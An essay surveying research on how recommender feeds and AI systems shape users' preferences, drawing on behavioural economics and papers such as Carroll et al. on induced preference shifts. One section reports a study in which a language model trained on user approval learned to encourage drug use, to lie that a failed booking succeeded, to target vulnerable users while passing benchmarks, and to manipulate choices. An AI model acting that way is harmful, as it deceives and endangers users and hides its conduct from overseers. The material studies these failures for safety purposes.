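In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song gave smartphone users an app that measured their phone use and let some of them limit their own future use. Participants used the limits without being paid to, and spent less time on their phones. The researchers also paid a separate group to cut down temporarily. That group kept using their phones less after the payments stopped, which suggests that part of everyday use is habit.

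In standard economic theory, a person with consistent preferences gains nothing by restricting her own later choices, because if she wants to stop after half an hour, she'll stop. A limit is useful only to someone who expects to want something different when the time comes. Choosing a limit is therefore a revealed preference that agrees with what people say they want, though, as in Ruth's case, it doesn't settle which preference should count. Some participants may also have set limits because they thought the researchers, who were studying phone use, expected it.

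In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel and colleagues found a gap that is unrelated to self-control. They asked college students to put a price on giving up TikTok or Instagram for some weeks, either on their own or along with the other students at their university. Many wanted to be paid to quit on their own but would have paid to have everyone, including themselves, quit together.

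In an invented example, Ruth would want $40 to quit her app for a month while her friends stayed on it, but would pay $15 for a month in which neither she nor her friends used it. An economist who saw only the $40 would overestimate the app's value to her, because part of that sum would compensate her for being the only one to miss the jokes and plans, a loss the app itself creates. She is better off using the app than being left out, and would be better off still if it went away. Her nightly use is rational, and more willpower or reflection would not change it.

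A platform's log can't reveal this preference because no user can choose a world without the platform. An assistant that works for Ruth alone can't offer her that choice. If it learned that she wished the app didn't exist and blocked it only for her, it would give her the outcome she values least. This kind of gap also concerns the platform as a whole, so it is weak evidence of which posts she would like to see while she is on it.

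### Instagram's claim about satisfaction

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, says users are less satisfied without ranking, although the evidence so far might suggest that people would be happier with a feed that ignored their engagement. In September 2026, while the Australian government was consulting on a law that would require platforms to let users turn ranking off, he told reporters in Australia that engagement falls by as much as half on a chronological feed. He added that Instagram asks users every day whether they are satisfied overall and whether particular posts were worth their time, and that both measures drop steeply without ranking (Infobae, *Director de Instagram afirma que los usuarios “acabarán saturados de contenido”*, 2026).

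Constantin (2026), in *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*, replies that the law is meant to reduce time on the platform, so Mosseri has presented its goal as a warning. This answers the engagement figure well but does not address the claim about satisfaction, which matters more here. If people say their time on a chronological feed was less worthwhile, then their stated preference favours the algorithmic ranking.

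Mosseri also gave a plausible reason, which is that brands and publishers post far more often than friends do, so a chronological feed fills up with their posts. Constantin accepts this but argues that Instagram helped cause it by rewarding professional accounts for posting a lot. If so, that matters for whether Instagram deserves blame, but a user who switched to a chronological feed now would still get the brands' posts.

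The claim deserves little weight as it stands. Instagram has money at stake, and Mosseri gave no exact satisfaction figures and did not say how the company compared the two groups. If Instagram looked at people who chose the chronological setting, those people may have been less satisfied to begin with. A survey inside the app also misses part of what people gain by using it less. Someone who gets bored after ten minutes and goes to bed early might rate the ten minutes poorly but be glad of the sleep.

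Still, the direction agrees with the Twitter audit, where the ranked timeline did slightly better overall. But the audit found a difference close to zero, while Mosseri describes a collapse. This could be because the platforms differ, or because rating ten tweets is different from using a feed for weeks. The audit also left out advertisements and measured what people wanted more of, whereas Instagram asks whether a post was worth the time.

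Mosseri guessed that the share of Australian users on the chronological setting is in the low single digits. This is weak evidence of what people prefer, because he attributed it to users not knowing the option exists, and in Australia the app returns to the ranked feed each time someone reopens it. According to 24 Chasa's *Шефът на Инстаграм*, a Bulgarian report on the same briefing, he also said that ranking ends up optimising too much for what the company can measure and undervalues what is harder to measure.

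### What a survey answer measures

People may give the answer that makes them look good, and the risk depends a lot on the question. Milli and colleagues cite earlier research in which American adults said that platforms amplify hostile and divisive content but should not. It would be awkward to answer that platforms should. Kim and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by never labelling a post as divisive or low-quality, and by having participants build feeds for invented characters. Using these characters may have reduced the pressure to look good, but it also made the answers less informative about what participants want for themselves.

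In the Twitter audit, some people may have said "no" to angry political tweets because wanting them seems shameful, but this is unlikely to explain most of the result. If it did, they should also have turned down angry tweets about their opponents, yet hostility towards the other side was about as common in the timeline built from their answers as in the engagement timeline.

Aspiration is harder to detect because the person may be sincere. When Ruth asks for long articles, she may be describing the reader she would like to be. Questions about an ideal feed encourage such answers, and Kim and colleagues used the word "ideal" in their instructions. Questions about a tweet someone has just read are less likely to produce such answers, because the person has some experience of what they are judging. If Ruth wants to become someone who reads long articles, a system that serves her should probably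 take that into account, but it shouldn't predict that she will enjoy the first one.

Fatigue may have made some answers careless, since rating twenty tweets on a dozen questions takes about half an hour. Nearly 15 per cent of the completed surveys in the audit failed an attention check. Milli and colleagues discarded those, but some careless answers surely got through. Fatigue affected both timelines about equally, because their tweets were shuffled into one list. Careless answers of this kind make a real difference look smaller. They would not by themselves make political tweets count against the ranking, but they could have hidden a larger preference for the engagement timeline overall.

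Some people may have no settled preference to report. Participants told Kim and colleagues that many users don't care much about what is in their feeds, and that the same person can want different things on different days.

Behaviour has the advantage that people give up time for it, but asking people about an option lets them judge it when its pull is weaker and reject things they would have stared at. Kim and colleagues accept that "true" preferences may be impossible to establish, but argue that answers given with time to reflect come closer to them than clicks do. That seems right when the question is about something specific that the person has tried. It is much less clear for broad wishes about news or quality, where people lose nothing by being wrong about themselves.

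Comparisons are also safer than single answers. If the same people answer the same question about two feeds, a habit of saying "yes" or of sounding serious raises both scores and mostly cancels out. So the audit deserves more weight than the coins, even though its effects are smaller. But its participants rated single tweets and never spent time using a feed built from their answers. A better test would randomly assign people to such a feed for a few months and ask everyone each week whether their time on it was well spent, including those who had stopped opening the app.

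## Preferences that the feed itself has produced

Asking Ruth every week whether her time was well spent would miss one kind of harm. After a year of clips, she might sincerely answer yes because watching them has changed what she likes. Kleinberg and colleagues set this possibility aside by assuming that watching does not change a user's tastes. Without that assumption, there are three possible explanations for Ruth watching those forty clips.

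The feed may have *revealed* a preference. Ruth always enjoyed short comedy, the ranking model found it for her, and if the app shut down she would look for it elsewhere. The feed may instead have *triggered* behaviour that goes against her preference, as when autoplay keeps her watching past her time limit, and then she might be glad if the app shut down. Or it may have *created* a preference. Three years ago a video of a stranger restoring a rusty vice would have bored her, but now she looks forward to such videos. A created preference is a preference shift, a change in what she wants rather than just in what she does.

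Having a user close the app for a month would help to identify behaviour that the app merely triggers, because she wouldn't miss it. It would not show whether the feed had revealed or created her taste for certain clips, since she would miss them either way. To tell, we would need to know what she wanted before she joined, or what she would want now if she had never joined. The platform's log shows neither, because it begins when she signs up. Surveys don't solve the problem. Years of ranked timelines may have helped to form the tastes of the people who rated tweets for Milli and colleagues.

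### Sour grapes and acquired tastes

The philosopher Jon Elster called wants of this kind *adaptive preferences* in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. He really no longer wants them, so if welfare is the satisfaction of wants, nothing is wrong with his situation. Elster objected that the fox stopped wanting the grapes because he couldn't have them, so his contentment doesn't show that he loses nothing by going without. The change also happens without the fox's awareness. Elster contrasted it with character planning, in which someone deliberately trains herself to want what she can have, and with learning from experience.

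If Ruth's feed stopped showing her long articles because she rarely opened them, and she lost interest in articles because she no longer saw good ones, she is like the fox in the fable, which thinks less of what it can't reach. The restoration videos fit the fable less neatly because Ruth has come to think more of them, but here too her preference has adapted to what is available.

Her taste for restoration videos may be sincere and last for years, but there would still be reason to doubt what it shows about her values. Its stability is weak evidence in its favour, because the feed that produced the taste still reinforces it every night. Her satisfaction is weak evidence too. If the feed could have made her equally content with puzzles or conspiracy videos, her contentment with restoration videos doesn't show that they were a good thing to give her.

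One objection to discounting a preference because a feed produced it is that every preference has causes. Ruth's respect for long articles may come from a father who read the newspaper at breakfast and a school that praised her for doing the same. She didn't choose those influences either, and if having a cause discredited a preference, she would have no preferences left for a system to serve.

We need a way to tell acceptable causes of preferences from unacceptable ones. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, report a test from the philosopher Ben Colburn. Colburn argues that hidden influences undermine a person's autonomy because she cannot correctly understand why she has the preferences they gave her. Manipulation and induced addiction fail the test, while learning and character planning pass.

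The test identifies much of what is troubling about feeds, but it seems too strict, since few people know why they like the food they grew up with and nobody thinks that liking is suspect. It also seems too lenient, since a platform could publish its ranking code and explain it to Ruth in plain language without making the result any better for her. It may matter more that her father, unlike her feed, would probably have noticed if newspapers had made her miserable and stopped encouraging her. An engagement-optimised feed adjusts only to engagement, so it would keep strengthening a taste that was bad for her as long as she kept watching.

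Elster also suggested that reversibility helps to tell adaptation from learning. The fox would want the grapes again if someone lowered the branch, but a person who has learned that grapes give her a rash would not. Researchers could test this for feeds by having people switch the ranking off and checking whether their preferences change back.

### What happened when people changed feeds

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some consenting users of Facebook and Instagram a chronological feed instead of the default ranking for three months during the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. According to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, content from untrustworthy sources rose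 by 68.8 per cent on Facebook, from a base of 2.6 per cent of the feed, and uncivil posts fell by 43 per cent. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant change in polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

Related experiments had similar results. CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook* reports that removing most reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds for three months lowered their knowledge of the news but did not significantly affect their political attitudes. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* found that reducing people's exposure to politically congenial sources had no measurable effect on polarization. On YouTube, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* found that different recommendations changed what people watched and for how long but had little effect on their opinions.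 Participants watched only five videos, and the researchers say their design does not address long-term exposure.

Frances Haugen, the former Facebook product manager who disclosed thousands of the company's internal documents, criticised the timing of the chronological-feed test. She said that by the autumn of 2020, thousands of users had already joined huge groups that would fill a chronological feed with problematic posts (Stars and Stripes, 2023). Her point applies to any experiment that removes ranking for people who have had it for years. If ranking changed them early on, a few months without it may not change them back, and an experimenter would then find no effect.

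In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of switching algorithmic ranking on and off. In the summer of 2023, they paid active American users of X to stay on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks. About a quarter of the 4,965 people who finished had used the chronological feed beforehand. The researchers compared the participants who switched in each direction with similar users who kept their original feed. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

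| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the middle column are statistically significant, but none of those in the last column are. When Gauthier and colleagues combined the questions on policy and current events into one index, switching ranking on moved the index by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, and switching it off moved it by 0.02 in the same direction. The reported P value for switching it off implies a margin of error from about −0.03 to +0.06, so a reversal as large as the original effect is very unlikely. Neither switch affected which party people supported or how much they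 disliked the other party.

Nobody in the experiment switched ranking on and then off again, so it does not establish that switching ranking off fails to undo its effects. The people who gave up ranking had chosen it, or left it on, long before the study began, and they may differ from people who had avoided it. The researchers found the same asymmetry after adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics, but they acknowledge that unmeasured traits could contribute. The University of St. Gallen's press release, *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), omits this caveat and attributes the asymmetry to people continuing to follow the same accounts.

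That explanation is still a good one. X's ranking showed people more posts by conservative activists, and people who had switched ranking on began to follow such accounts. The researchers also recorded what some participants would see on the chronological feed, which draws only on accounts a person follows. Conservative accounts' share of that feed was 9 percentage points higher among people who had switched ranking on than among those who had not. The sample was small, but the finding supports the earlier worry that ranking had already shaped the chronological timeline in the Twitter audit. It also complicates Elster's test, because switching back to the chronological feed may not restore the old conditions, so a change that survives the switch may only look like learning.

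These results are about political opinions, which are not the same as wants. The effects on opinion seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved. The choice of accounts to follow is closer to what people want from a feed. The experiment shows that ranking changed this choice, but not what kind of change it was. The feed may have revealed an existing preference in some new followers and given others a taste they would not otherwise have had.

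### Forecasting a shift before it happens

A recommender can have an incentive to change its user's tastes even if nobody designed it to. Suppose a system plans Ruth's next ten evenings. If it shows her articles, she gets 2 units of satisfaction an evening, or 20 in all. If it instead uses the first two evenings to dull her interest in articles and build a taste for clips, she gets nothing from those two evenings but 3 units from each of the eight evenings of clips that follow, or 24 in all. By her original tastes, those eight evenings are worth only 0.5 each, or 4 in all. A system that maximises her total satisfaction, measured each evening by her tastes at the time, will change her tastes because 24 is more than 20.

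Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose that designers forecast such shifts before they release a new ranking policy. Their method represents Ruth's tastes and each item as lists of numbers, *u* and *x*, and multiplies the two to get the item's value to her. It assumes that she picks from the menu *s* on her screen according to

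*P*(*x* | *s*, *u*) ∝ *P*(*s* = *x*) × exp(β *u*·*x*)

She is more likely to pick an item if the menu contains more of that kind and if the item suits her current tastes. The number β measures how reliably she picks what suits her.

The method uses a neural network to learn how tastes change from the logs, rather than assuming it. The network takes the menus a user has seen and her picks, and estimates her tastes at the next step. Training adjusts the network until these estimates predict her actual picks well. To try out a new policy, the designers have it offer a menu, use the network to simulate a pick, and add that pick to the history for the next round. They use many such runs to forecast how the policy would change people's tastes.

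Carroll and colleagues then need a baseline to compare the forecast with. Ideally, this would be how Ruth's tastes would develop if she could see and take in everything available, with no recommender choosing for her. No one can observe that, so they use a recommender that shows random items, and they call the result *natural preference shifts*. To measure the distance between the two futures, they take the items she would choose under the new policy and calculate how much less those items would be worth to her if her tastes had developed naturally. If Ruth's tastes would naturally have stayed as they are, the clip plan has a distance of 24 − 4 = 20 and the article plan a distance of zero.

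The last step builds the comparison into training. The recommender is trained to maximise the total value of the chosen items as judged by the user's current tastes, her starting tastes and her natural tastes, which count equally in the experiments. Ruth's articles would score 20 + 20 + 20 = 60, and the clip plan 24 + 4 + 4 = 32. This discourages influence without forbidding it, since the clip plan would score higher if the changed Ruth valued each evening of clips at more than 6.5.

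Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, because nobody can check an estimate against a real person's true tastes. They set up the simulation so that users with certain tastes chose more predictably, which let a recommender get more engagement from them. The table gives average results for recommenders trained directly on these simulated users.

| Recommender | By current tastes | By starting tastes | By natural tastes | Sum |
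|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 9.7 |
| Long-sighted, no penalty | 7.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 | 6.3 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.2 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 12.9 |
| Long-sighted, with penalty | 5.3 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 16.1 |

Without a penalty, the long-sighted recommender got the most engagement and drove people's tastes into one small region. People's eventual choices had slightly negative value when judged by their original tastes. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement from 7.5 to 5.3. The paper calls this loss slight, but it is almost 30 per cent, which is a large loss for a company that sells attention.

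A real platform would have to rely on the network's forecasts, so the researchers also used them to train and evaluate recommenders. The network ranked the recommenders correctly, but it gave the unpenalised one a score of 7.2 when its true score was 3.4. It underestimated harm most where harm was greatest. This is worrying if such forecasts are to be used as a safety check, though the result comes from a single simulation.

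Choosing the baseline is a deeper difficulty. Random items from an app that mostly carries clips are mostly clips, so Ruth's "natural" tastes would adapt to them as well. The simulated users adapt this way by design, because their tastes follow a model from economics in which people drift towards wanting what they expect to get, much as the fox does. Starting tastes have a similar problem, because if someone has used ranked feeds for years, those feeds may already have shaped her tastes before the measurements began. Recovering what she would have clicked or said without the feed is a separate statistical problem. A penalty on every departure from the baseline also penalises good ones, such as a lasting interest in astronomy that someone gradually develops through a feed.

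### Which Ruth should count

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) asked what a system should aim for if it knew exactly how its actions would change people. The usual mathematical model of sequential decisions, the Markov decision process, has one fixed reward function, which gives a number for how much an agent values each action in each situation. Their version adds the person's *cognitive state*, θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the outside situation.

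They call a problem *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. Ruth's ten evenings are ambiguous because her original tastes favour articles every night and her changed tastes favour clips every night. A designer then has to decide which evaluation to use. The table applies four of the paper's eight candidates to her case, again assuming that her tastes would have stayed the same without the system.

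| Tastes used to judge each evening | Articles | Influence, then clips | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those she has that evening | 20 | 24 | Clips |
| Those she has at the end | 20 | 24 | Clips |
| Those she had at the start | 20 | 4 | Articles |
| Those she would have had without the system | 20 | 4 | Articles |

Judging each evening by Ruth's tastes that evening seems fair, since those are the tastes she has as she lives through it. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained for long-term engagement already do this in effect, because each click reflects the user's tastes at the time. Over *N* evenings, the clip plan yields 3(*N* − 2) and the articles yield 2*N*, so changing Ruth's tastes scores higher only if the system plans more than six evenings ahead. The paper proves a general version for cases where there are two possible sets of tastes and the change cannot be reversed.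 If the changed user gives a higher average reward in the long run, a system that plans far enough ahead will change her.

Planning only one evening ahead would protect Ruth, because influencing her gains the system nothing on the first night, but it doesn't protect people in general. A system that ignores later effects will keep serving clickbait, which gets clicks today but makes people trust the feed less afterwards. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning periods.

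Using Ruth's tastes at the end has some appeal because people often understand their lives better in hindsight. But it gives the system even more freedom to change her, since her earlier tastes no longer count at all. According to the paper, this resembles the standard way of training chatbots, in which people rate answers after reading them. A chatbot can earn a good rating by flattering the rater or hiding information from them.

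Loyalty to her starting tastes gives the right answer in the table, provided that someone measured them before the feed changed her. If the measurements began a year later, a system following the same rule would keep her on clips and, if she drifted back towards articles, steer her to clips again. The paper calls this *lock-in*. The rule can even push a person away from the tastes it is meant to protect. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though the life would not make him happy. An assistant following the rule urges him to become one. He then hates being a poet, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because he used to want it.

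Relying on the tastes she would have had without the system avoids lock-in, but it gives up on improving those tastes and can still push the poet into poetry. Under a stricter rule, the system serves whatever she wants at each moment but may not alter how her tastes develop. In most of the paper's examples, the only policy that satisfies this rule is to do nothing. Designers could also treat one set of tastes as correct, such as those she would have without cognitive biases, but then someone has to defend the choice.

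The remaining candidate is the paper's proposal. It permits a policy only if the policy scores at least as well as having no system under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the permitted policies, it picks one that no other improves on for every self. This guarantees that the system leaves no version of Ruth worse off. But suppose an evening without the system is worth 1.5 to either Ruth, and the changed Ruth values an article at 0.5. Ten evenings of articles are worth 5 to her, compared with 15 for no system, so the rule excludes them. It also excludes the clip plan, which is worth 4 to the original Ruth, compared with 15 for no system. No mixture of articles and clips meets the condition for both, so the system must do nothing. That seems too cautious, because the preferences of a Ruth who need never exist can block something the actual Ruth wants.

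None of the eight candidates works everywhere, and I doubt that a cleverer formula of the same kind would, because something that matters is missing from the numbers. The same numbers could describe ten evenings with a music teacher, in which Ruth sits through two dull evenings of fugues and then enjoys eight of Bach that she would once have found tedious. Yet most people would approve of the teacher and object to the feed. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own examples, and note that preferences about how one's preferences change cannot be expressed directly in the model. They remain cautiously hopeful, because people manage to help friends whose tastes change, even without a theory of which self counts.

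### Training a language model on approval

Chat assistants can influence people more directly than a feed can, because they write their own material. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the effects of training an assistant on its users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with ordinary safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate the conversations. They then trained the model to imitate conversations with especially high ratings and avoid those with especially low ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

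Within a few rounds the model learned harmful ways to earn approval. When users in a therapy-like chat wanted encouragement to take drugs or steal, the model encouraged them. When a booking tool failed, the model told users that the booking had succeeded. It agreed with political opinions, however extreme. These failures are serious, but they mostly involve indulging a wish the user already had or deceiving her about the facts.

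Only one of the four settings resembles creating a preference. Simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. If they went ahead, the simulation gave them a good experience, which could raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic. It shows that training on approval can teach a model to steer an undecided person towards a choice if making that choice leads the person to give higher ratings, but it doesn't show how often real people's choices affect their ratings in this way.

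The most important result comes from a version of the therapy setting in which only 2 per cent of users rewarded bad advice. Their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise these users and give them harmful replies, while it still treated nearly everyone else well. The danger therefore remains even if most people would never reward such behaviour, because a model that can tell users apart can learn a different policy for each kind.

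The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in ordinary safety examples did not help much in the therapy setting, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training stopped the lies in the booking task, but the trained model began to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. This persuasion is closer to changing what a person wants than lying was, and it is harder to detect.

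Williams and colleagues ran no experiments with real users, partly because it would be unethical to expose people to such a model. They point to research from the same year in which models trained on human ratings learned to mislead the people who checked their answers to factual and coding questions. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model excessively flattering. The company later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down had probably contributed. Both cases show that training on human approval can reward flattery and deception outside a simulation, but neither included a test of whether the models gave anyone lasting new wants.

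Such changes would be hard to detect with the usual tests. On public benchmarks for flattery and toxic language, the model that had learned to exploit 2 per cent of its therapy users scored about the same as before training. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting conversations like those the model was trained on, which usually only the developer can do.

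## Choosing which choices count: normative preference in economics

Economists who advise on pensions or health insurance also have to decide which of a person's conflicting choices to serve, though usually nobody has been reshaping her tastes. Most have assumed that people choose what is best for them. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) argue in *How are Preferences Revealed?* that revealed preferences, which explain a person's choices, can differ from normative preferences, which reflect her actual interests. A ten-year-old who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla shows both. But a worker who puts all her retirement savings into her employer's shares may do so only because she misjudges the risk. In surveys, workers on average rate such shares as safer than a diversified fund.

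### When a choice is poor evidence

Beshears and colleagues list five signs that a choice may not reflect the chooser's interests: she accepted a default, the options were complicated, she had little experience of the results, she responded to someone's marketing, or the costs and benefits fall at different times. They illustrate the power of defaults with four companies' retirement plans. After six months, between 25 and 43 per cent of new employees had joined when they had to sign up, compared with between 86 and 96 per cent when the companies enrolled everyone who didn't object. Unless the two groups of employees had very different interests, at least one of those rates is a poor guide to what they wanted.

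Autoplay is a default of the same kind, since another clip starts unless Ruth does something. Her case also involves timing. Suppose that stopping after half an hour costs her 4 units of fun tonight and brings 6 units of benefit tomorrow, when she is rested. In a standard model of present bias, a person gives full weight to the present and multiplies everything later by some β below 1. With β at one half, and no other discounting, stopping has these values:

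*decided the evening before:* −½ × 4 + ½ × 6 = 1

*decided during the session:* −4 + ½ × 6 = −1

So she plans to stop and then keeps watching, although her enjoyment of the clips and her need for sleep are the same in both lines. These numbers come from Beshears and colleagues, who conclude that revealed preference can't be a reliable guide in such a case without a further normative assumption.

They suggest six ways to estimate normative preferences and regard none as ideal. An economist can remove the default and make people decide, study people with long experience, average out errors across many people, ask people what they want, or give extra weight to the choices of experts and well-trained people. She can also build a model that includes both people's interests and their errors, estimate it from data, and state which parts should count.

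Long experience is less helpful for inferring what people want from feeds than from most products. New credit-card holders pay about four times as much in fees as people who have had a card for at least four years, and paying a fee cuts a cardholder's chance of paying it again the next month by a third. The experienced customers' behaviour is better evidence of what cardholders want. But Beshears and colleagues make this claim for stable environments, and Ruth's feed adapts to her while she is getting used to it. If it has also changed her tastes, her habits after five years may be a worse guide to what she values than those of her first week.

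They advise governments to steer people only when several measures of normative preference agree, and to leave them free to choose otherwise. When the measures conflict, a government should withdraw. A recommender system can't withdraw in the same way, because it has to put something at the top of the feed.

### A rule that never overrules a choice

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008; final version 2009), Bernheim and Rangel try to judge welfare without any theory of what lies behind a choice. In their view, choices deserve respect because they are choices, whatever they reflect.

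They describe a choice situation by a set of options, X, and an *ancillary condition*, d. An ancillary condition is a feature of the occasion that may affect what a person picks but that the analyst does not count as part of what she gets. Examples are the time of choosing, the order of a list and the presence of a default. C(X, d) contains whatever she is willing to choose from X under condition d. The analyst also decides which situations are relevant to welfare, and these form the set G. A person *unambiguously chooses* x over y if she never chooses y when x is available in any situation in G. In symbols,

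*x* ≻ *y* if and only if *y* ∉ *C*(*X*, *d*) for every (*X*, *d*) in *G* where *X* contains both *x* and *y*.

Suppose that on Tuesday evening Ruth can stop after half an hour, watch all forty clips, or watch until two in the morning. She has all three options in each of the following situations.

| Situation | What Ruth chooses |
|---|---|
| Autoplay on, deciding as she goes | Forty clips |
| Autoplay off, tapping to start each clip | Half an hour |
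| Choosing on Monday evening, with a setting that binds on Tuesday | Half an hour |

If all three situations count, the rule leaves half an hour and forty clips unranked, because she has chosen each when the other was available, but it ranks both above watching until two, which she never chooses. A system following the rule would avoid keeping her up until two but would have no reason to favour either of the other evenings. It also couldn't treat autoplay as harmful, because changing only an ancillary condition always has an ambiguous effect on welfare, as Bernheim and Rangel show.

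If we exclude the situation with autoplay on, half an hour ranks above forty clips, because Ruth chooses half an hour in both remaining situations. If we kept only the situation with autoplay on, forty clips would rank higher.

There is a good argument for a rule this cautious. Bernheim and Rangel prove that any rule that ranks more pairs must sometimes overrule a choice. If their rule does not rank x above y, then in some situation in G the person was willing to choose y when x was available. A rule that does rank x above y must treat that choice as a mistake.

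The ranking also can't run in a circle if G covers every finite set of options. Suppose Ruth sees two videos at a time and picks jokes over news, news over restoration videos, and restoration videos over jokes. When she sees all three, she picks jokes. The rule puts jokes above news and news above restoration videos, but leaves jokes and restoration videos unranked because she has chosen each over the other once.

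The drawback is that one contrary choice can cancel any number of others. If Ruth stopped after half an hour on 364 nights and watched forty clips on one, the rule would leave the two options unranked as long as that night counted. An analyst could dismiss that night as noise, but she would need a model of Ruth's behaviour to justify doing so. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) reports that plausible restrictions can narrow down preferences, or even identify them exactly, when choices vary with seemingly arbitrary factors. The conclusions then depend on those restrictions as well as on the choices.

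### Which situations to exclude

Bernheim and Rangel want narrow grounds for exclusion. They would exclude a situation if the person misperceived her options, for instance because she was inattentive, forgot something relevant or forecast the results wrongly. They mention American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road, and so may step in front of a bus without choosing to. If the evidence of misperception is weak, the analyst can label a situation provisionally suspect and check how much her conclusions depend on excluding it.

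This test excludes autoplay on some nights but not on others. If the next clip starts before Ruth has thought about stopping, she has overlooked an option, much as the visitor has. Researchers could check for this by interrupting her and asking how long she thinks she has been watching. But when she overrides the time-limit notice, she can see that she could stop. Excluding those nights needs another reason, such as that tired people care too much about the next clip, which is already a judgement about how much they ought to care.

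People can also disagree about what her options are. Perhaps Ruth enjoys the way one clip runs into the next, so that forty clips with autoplay make a better evening than forty clips with a tap before each. If these are different options, her choices no longer conflict, but we also learn less from them about which evening is best. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if someone else made the choice, as the colour of a car would. Autoplay combines the smooth run of clips, which by this test is part of the experience, with having to act in order to stop, which is a condition of choice. An experimenter could separate them by having Ruth choose a length at the start and then letting the clips run without a break.

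Bernheim and Rangel point out that people disagree about which choices to trust. Some trust a choice made at a distance because it avoids lapses of self-control, while others trust a choice made in the moment because a person properly appreciates the reward only then. On the first view, Ruth's choice the evening before looks safer because no clip is playing. Asking her in advance which of her choices should count does not resolve the disagreement, because she would answer from the same distance as when she set the limit.

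Choices made in advance can also depend on the chooser's state at the time. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack than those who chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. Ruth might likewise set a strict limit on a morning when she has slept badly and a generous one after a good evening of clips.

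The influence of the feed is harder to remove. Suppose after three years on the app Ruth chooses restoration videos over long articles in all three situations. The rule now ranks the videos higher, and excluding autoplay changes nothing. Comparing situations can reveal an influence that operates in only some of them, but a taste the feed has created affects them all. The analyst could add a choice from before Ruth joined, when she would have picked the article, and the two would then be unranked. Excluding every choice since Ruth joined would rank the article higher, but it would also discard whatever she has learned in three years about what she enjoys.

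Excluding a choice therefore involves a view about which influences are acceptable, and the rule can't provide that view. The rule does make disagreements easier to locate, because two people who reach different conclusions about Ruth must say which of her choices they are setting aside.

### The rational agent inside the person

Bernheim and Rangel accept that some conflicts will remain after every justified exclusion. Other economists hope to resolve them by working out what a person would have chosen without errors of reasoning. Infante and colleagues call this *preference purification*, a term from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. In their main example, a cafeteria customer named Joe takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. This approach assumes that Joe has a *latent* preference between the two and that the display sometimes leads him to choose against it.

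Their argument against this approach has five steps:

1. Purifiers define latent preferences as those a person would reveal with full attention and information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. (This is close to what philosophers call informed preference.)
2. They treat latent preferences as the person's own judgements about what is good for her. This lets them claim that they are helping her by her own standards.
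3. Latent preferences can settle a conflict between her actual choices only if they don't themselves vary with the context.
4. Purifiers must therefore assume that reasoning without errors would give her a ranking of the options that is the same in every context.
5. They have not described this reasoning or given any grounds for thinking that it would produce such a ranking.

Infante and colleagues conclude that purifiers treat a human being as if she were a perfectly rational agent trapped in a faulty psychological shell.

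To support the last step, they imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but knows everything relevant, never miscalculates and has perfect self-control. He knows exactly how much the fruit would help his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. He may still be unable to work out which matters more, because there may be no correct way to weigh the two. If there isn't, he makes no error by taking whichever dish the display inclines him towards. If rationality required him to rank every pair of options, he would have to make up a preference, and it would not be one that Joe already has.

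Ruth may be in the same position when she weighs laughter tonight against sleep tomorrow. If she thinks she has been watching for fifteen minutes when it has been fifty, she has made a mistake, and we can correct it without imagining an ideal Ruth inside her. But she may know the time and still give laughter more weight at eleven at night than at seven in the morning. Then there may be no fact about which weighting is really hers. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity. They show that choices can be inconsistent without being mistaken, but they don't establish how often inconsistent choices are mistakes.

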